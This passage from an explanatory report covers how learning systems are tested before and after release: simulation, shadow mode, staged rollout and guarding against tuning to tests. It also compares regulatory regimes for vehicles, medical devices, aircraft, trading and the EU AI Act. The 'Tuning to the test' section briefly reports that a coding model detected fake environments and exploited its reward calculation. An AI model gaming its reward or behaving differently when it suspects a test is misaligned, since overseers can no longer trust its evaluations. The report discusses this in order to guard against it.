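Retesting can also take a lot of computing. The 150,000 flights for a frozen version of the drone amount to 25,000 hours. To release a version every five hours, as Cursor can, the company would need 5,000 simulators running at real-time speed. Frequent updates also give the tests more chances to miss something. Suppose one update in 100 is dangerous and the tests catch 95% of those. Then one update in 2,000 would be a dangerous one that the tests missed, which at Cursor's fastest pace is almost one a year.

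### Silent running and limited release

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from simulation to full release in stages. A drone also needs hardware tests along the way. The team can first connect the real flight computer to the simulator, which would reveal delays like those that made Eschmann and colleagues' drones bob. It can then fly real drones over empty ground.

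The next stage is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the new system receives real inputs and records what it would do while the existing system remains in use. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test of this kind for a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022, the model listed 100 people at risk, while the existing process still determined who received help with their rent. Only 12 of the 100 received it. Another 17 neither asked for help nor received any, and became homeless within a year. The test showed that the model could find people whom the existing process missed. It could not show whether help with the rent would have kept them housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial.

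Silent running can also reveal faults that isolated tests miss, as it did for 40% of the regressions in Qin and colleagues' experiment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that when an AI agent runs silently, the team has to block every action with lasting effects, such as sending an email. Silent running is a form of replay, so the team should keep the drone's controller frozen during this stage or discard what it learns.

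In a limited release, the new system handles a small share of the work. Waymo decides which cities and conditions a new version may drive in, how quickly to roll it out across the fleet and how many miles it may cover, then compares its performance with the predictions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting criteria in advance for stopping such a release.

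A limited release is too small to confirm the drone's failure rate, since 3,000 flights without a serious failure show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The team can instead check the simulator's prediction for a more common event, such as the backup taking over. If the simulator predicts 20 takeovers in the first 1,000 flights and there are 45, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the team should stop and find the cause.

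After full release, monitoring should give early warning if the system responds differently from the one that passed its assessment, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). A learning drone will respond differently, so the team needs to know how much change is normal. The simulated lifetimes show the range of each parameter after, for example, 100 or 500 flights. When a drone's parameters fall outside these ranges, the company can ground it, restore its factory settings and add the conditions it met to the simulator.

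The team also defines which changes require new tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists software upgrades, new vehicles and wider operating domains. A new sensor or a longer interval between resets would be a reason to retest the drone. If an update fails, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole earlier configuration, including the data processing that the model depends on, along with the model.

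### Tuning to the test

If a team uses the same tests for every version, the system will tend to do well on those tests and less well elsewhere. The system can make this worse. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, explains that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark. They are probably right, but both of Composer's exploits arose during training on real use, because they took advantage of how the company calculated the reward.

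Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even if nobody tunes anything. A drone with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test of 30,000 flights. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Doubling the test to about 60,000 flights for each version is enough to bring that chance back to 5%. This works only if each version gets new seeds, because otherwise the developers can fix the particular flights that failed last time.

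Another remedy is to separate the tests that guide development from the ones that decide on release. Waymo's engineers use "hillclimbing" metrics to track whether each version is improving. These metrics inform the release review but are not among the 12 formal criteria. A team can also have outsiders hold a secret set of scenarios, and add new ones from silent running and incidents. Secret scenarios also become less useful with repeated use, because the developers learn something about them each time they see a score.

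New scenarios make it harder to compare versions, so the team should keep some of the old ones. Running both also measures how closely the system has been tuned to the old scenarios. If a version passes 99.9% of the old scenarios but only 98% of new ones written to be equally difficult, its failure rate on the new scenarios is 20 times as high, and the team should not count the old result towards release.

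## What regulators require for vehicles, medical devices, aircraft and trading

The drone company set its own limits and decided which updates needed new tests. Makers of cars, medical devices, aircraft and trading programs must also satisfy regulators. Regulators in all four fields accept some evidence from simulation, but they differ on how to check the simulator and whether a system may keep changing after approval.

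### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the forum that writes the UN's vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. They have the same technical requirements but different legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in this group considers adopting all or part of the template and explains in writing if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

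The binding regulation is not yet in force, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to be within about a month. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer has four main duties:

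- Safety management: it runs an audited system for controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life.
- Test environments: it shows that its tests, including any simulator, are credible.
- Safety case: it sets out a documented argument, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Monitoring in service: it tracks how the vehicles perform on the road and reports serious events.

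UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the testing as a combination of simulation, test tracks and real roads, so a manufacturer cannot rely on simulation alone. The authority or its assessor reviews the results and may run further tests to confirm them. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let assessors run these further tests in simulation too, with scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. But an assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator will reproduce its errors, so a few runs on a track would be a stronger check.

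### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

The EU already had approval rules for driverless vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They ask the manufacturer to demonstrate five properties of its simulator:

- capability, meaning what it can reproduce and what the risks of using it are
- accuracy, meaning how closely its results match real measurements
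- correctness, meaning whether its code and data are sound
- usability, meaning what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the operating domain and the tests in question.

To do this, the manufacturer documents the simulator's assumptions and limits, checks the code, and varies the inputs to see which affect the results most. It then compares simulated runs with physical tests and estimates the remaining uncertainty. Varying the inputs could have revealed the fault in the Habitat simulator, because the robots' scores changed when sliding along walls was switched off.

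Under these rules, the manufacturer has to justify an error limit for each use of a simulator, and the authority has to judge whether that limit is strict enough. The rules do not set one limit for every simulator, and probably could not, because the same error matters more in some situations than in others. An error of 5% in a stopping distance of 40 m is 2 m, which rarely matters on an empty motorway but can decide whether a car hits a pedestrian.

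In October 2026, the international standards body ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in both replay and closed-loop use. The scheme does not cover validating individual simulation models.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that the January draft of the UN rules extended to the qualifications of individual simulator staff. It wants assessors to concentrate on whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. That is the better test where the outputs can be compared with real measurements. But there are almost no real measurements for fatal crashes, so the assessor has to rely partly on how the manufacturer built and checked the simulator.

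### When the driving software changes

An earlier UN regulation on software updates, No. 156, requires a manufacturer to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. The new rules also require manufacturers to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer group, welcomed this requirement because it should keep safety claims valid as the software and operating domain change.

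It is less clear how large a change should trigger a new assessment. UNECE's draft guidance for the new rules leaves "system updates and thresholds" for future work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also found the draft unclear on changes to the operating domain, and does not want small adjustments to require full recertification.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but they need an exemption to sell one that doesn't meet every federal standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set any conditions on an exemption once, for the vehicle's whole life, but found this impractical for driving systems that may start at low speed in one small area and later do much more. The agency now authorises what the system can currently do and can extend or tighten the terms later, which amounts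 to a staged release under its control.

All these arrangements suit a manufacturer that collects data from its fleet, trains a new version and sends the same update to every car. They would be hard to apply to cars that each retrain themselves on the road. A fleet of 1,000 cars could have 1,000 different versions within a week, and no authority could assess them one by one. Authorities would have to approve the learning procedure and the limits on it instead.

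### Fixed tests or a safety case

The UN rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (session record published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global rules but would prefer measurable limits for specific scenarios. It argues that nobody can currently measure whether a system drives as well as a "competent and careful" human, and points out that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough.

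The argument is especially strong in the United States, where the law requires vehicle standards to be objective. A manufacturer that certifies its own cars needs a standard it can check itself. Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but it worries more about leaving the judgement to the manufacturer. It wants independent experts or the regulator to check safety cases. It also wants manufacturers to report miles driven as well as crashes, because ten crashes would be alarming over a million miles but might not be over 100 million.

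Supporters reply that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a fixed set of tests. UNECE's *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) reports that the trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers told the forum that the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the rules, says their key features are the safety case and continued learning from deployments.

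A published list of tests would be a poor substitute for a safety case, as supporters argue, because developers would tune their systems to it. Critics are still right to ask for numbers, because countries that apply the UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. If authorities judge safety cases differently, a manufacturer can apply to the most lenient one. Regulators could reduce this risk without a fixed list by requiring manufacturers to state their failure limits before testing and by keeping some scenarios secret.

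Some of these requirements may still change. The UN working group has three more years to develop the rules, NHTSA has begun work on its own performance requirements, and China is writing more detailed national rules.

### Medical devices and planned changes

Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let developers of automatic insulin controllers replace some animal trials with tests on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua created the simulation. It is closed-loop, meaning that the controller reads a patient's glucose level and chooses a dose, and the simulated body responds. Controllers that do well must still go through trials in people.

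The FDA's 2023 guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* sets the evidence needed for a simulator according to the risk of relying on it. The developer states the question the simulation will help answer, then considers how much the decision depends on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that replaces a trial needs stronger validation than one that only helps engineers choose between two prototypes. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology but not stand-alone machine-learning models, so a learned simulator would need a different justification.

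A developer who wants to change an AI device after approval can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. The developer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it, with the pass criteria fixed in advance.
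3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the testing will control those risks.

If a new version meets the criteria, the developer can release it without another application. Otherwise, the developer records the failure and does not release it. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically and different versions for different hospitals. This is the closest that regulators in any of the four fields come to approving a learning procedure.

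The changes must stay within the device's intended use. For example, the guidance describes software that alerts staff when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its developer could plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained software could also predict instability in advance, the developer would need a new application to market it for that purpose. A significant change to the plan itself normally needs a new review.

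A plan can still allow performance to decline gradually if its criteria are badly chosen. If each version's detection rate for emergencies may be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten updates could reduce the rate from 95% to 85% even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally approved prevents this. Under US law, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an existing one must likewise compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one that has since changed under a plan.

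### Aircraft and frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the strictest position on systems that learn in service. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in use. A developer can collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the paper includes no process for approving a model that keeps learning in flight.

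In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). They build on the concept paper and cover systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that learns during operation, and starts with the first.

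EASA recognises simulation as a standard way to show that an aircraft meets its requirements, alongside calculation, laboratory tests, ground tests and flight tests. The applicant agrees with EASA which methods to use for each requirement, and needs to support a simulation with real measurements. For machine learning, EASA also asks developers to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and test the model on data not used in training. They then test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

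After approval, a change that could appreciably affect safety counts as major and normally needs EASA's approval. An approved design organisation can sign off minor changes itself. An adaptive controller like the one on NASA's F-15 changes its weights many times during a single flight, so it doesn't fit this process.

The drawback of this caution is that an adaptive controller might save a damaged aircraft that would be lost with a frozen one. But adaptation can also interfere with the pilot's corrections, as it did on the F-15. EASA's position therefore seems reasonable until developers can show how such a controller behaves over many flights with real pilots.

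### Trading algorithms

EU rules on trading programs give firms much more freedom to change the system, but they require specific tests. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run them in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It must also check that the algorithm works correctly with each exchange's system.

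A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires exchanges to provide either facilities that simulate their live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or special test securities. Neither regulation sets a figure for how closely simulated prices must match real ones.

A trading algorithm's own orders move prices, and other traders respond to them. If a firm tests a learning algorithm on a recording of last month's prices, the algorithm may learn that it can sell any amount without lowering the price. A simulation that includes other traders is more realistic, but only if they react as real traders would. Some real traders are likely to be adaptive too, and Galla and Farmer found that several learners together can produce long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts.

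The first live use must also stay within the firm's limits on securities, order prices, the number of orders and the size of its positions. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

The firm must also stress-test its systems every year, using twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months and, in a separate test, twice its highest trading volume. These tests show whether the computers can handle the load, but a system that processes every message on time can still make bad trades.

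The six-month window can also make the test too easy. Suppose a firm's busiest day in a quiet half-year had 3 million messages, so it tests with 6 million. If a market shock then raises traffic to four times the old peak, the firm has to handle 12 million. The 2017 rules required exchanges to use their peak over five years, a period more likely to include a shock.

A firm can update its algorithm without asking a regulator, although a designated person has to approve substantial updates and the firm must record them. For an algorithm that adjusts itself every minute, the rules set no numerical limit on how much it can change before the total counts as a substantial update. The firm could set its own limit, for example on how far the parameters may drift before the algorithm has to go back to the test environment.

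### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across many fields and classifies certain uses as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Developers of a high-risk system must test it during development, and in any case before they sell it or put it into use, against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. The Act does not specify the thresholds, and it has no separate rules for validating a simulator.

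The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning. Changes that the maker specifies in advance and includes in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. This resembles the FDA's plans, but makers assess their own systems for most of the uses on the Act's list, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the planned changes are safe.

Makers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Kamalov and colleagues simulated an adaptive tutor whose grading errors held some students back. Such a tutor would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers systems that evaluate students to guide their learning. To meet the duty on biased outputs, its developers would need learning tests that run over many lessons.

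These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list.

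| Rules | When simulated evidence counts | How to validate the simulator | Whether the system may change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (UN, 2026) | Alongside track and road tests | The maker shows that it is credible for its purpose, and an assessor reviews this | Yes, through controlled updates; the threshold for a new assessment is unsettled |
| Medical devices (FDA) | For a stated question, sometimes in place of animal trials | The evidence must match the risk of relying on the simulator | Yes, within a plan approved in advance; other significant changes need a new review |
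| Aircraft (EASA) | Where EASA agrees to it as a method for a particular requirement | Real measurements must support it | Only as a new frozen version; there is no route yet for learning in service |
| Trading (EU) | Before first use and before substantial updates | Exchanges simulate their market as realistically as possible, with no set accuracy | Yes, but the firm must test and approve substantial updates itself |
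| High-risk AI (EU AI Act, from December 2027) | As part of testing against thresholds set in advance | No specific rule | Yes, if the original assessment covers the changes |
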